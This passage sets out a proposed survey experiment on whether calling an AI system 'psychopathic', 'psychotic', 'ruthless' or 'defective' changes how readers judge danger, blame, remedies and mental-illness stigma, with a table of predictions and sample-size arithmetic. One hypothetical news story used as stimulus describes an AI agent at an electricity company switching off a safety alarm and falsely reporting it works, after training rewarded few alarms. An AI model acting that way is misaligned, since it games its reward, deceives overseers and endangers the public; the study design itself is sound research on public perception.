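An experiment could test these claims by randomly assigning people to read one of eight short news stories. Four describe a serious incident, in which an AI agent at an electricity company switches off a safety alarm and reports that the alarm is working. The other four describe a harmless one, in which a captioning program like Norman writes gruesome captions for inkblots. Each story includes the same quotation from an expert, except that the expert calls the system "defective", "ruthless", "psychopathic" or "psychotic".

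Participants would then answer questions about:

- how dangerous this system is, and how dangerous AI is in general
- how much blame the developer, the operator and the AI deserve, first rated separately and then as shares of 100 points
- whether they support independent audits, retraining the system or banning it
- how they feel about a person with a mental illness.

For the last of these, researchers could adapt a scale in *From Interaction to Attitude* (2025), on which people rate statements about a character called Holly from 1 to 9, such as "I would feel unsafe around Holly". At the end, everyone would read what caused the incident, for example that training had rewarded the agent for keeping the number of alarms low. They would then answer the questions about blame and remedies again.

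The main views predict different results:

| Outcome | The label misleads people | The label draws attention to real risks | Only the facts matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived danger | "psychopathic" raises it for both incidents | "psychopathic" raises it mainly for the serious incident | the same for all four words |
| Developer's blame | lower with "psychopathic" | the same or higher | the same for all four words |
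| Preferred remedy | more support for a ban, less for retraining | more support for audits | the same for all four words |
| After learning the cause | people stick to their first answers | people change their answers to fit the cause | people change their answers equally in all groups |

If the critics are right about stigma, people who read "psychotic" or "psychopathic" will be more afraid of Holly. The label could have this effect even if it also draws attention to real risks.

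The study would need to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two words, with the usual 5% significance level, each word needs about this many participants:

n ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect as large as the courtroom label's effect on perceived danger (0.58) would take only about 47 people per word. Detecting one as small as its effect on sentencing (0.17) would take about 543 per word, or 2,172 for all four words. Hou and colleagues had about 360 people on each side of their largest comparison, so by this formula they could easily have missed an effect that small. Detecting a difference of 0.17 in the label's effect between the two incidents would take about four times as many people, or nearly 8,700.

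The comparison between "ruthless" and "psychopathic" would be the most useful to writers. If people judged the serious incident equally grave whichever word they read, but only "psychopathic" made them more afraid of Holly, a journalist could write "ruthless" without making the incident seem less serious.
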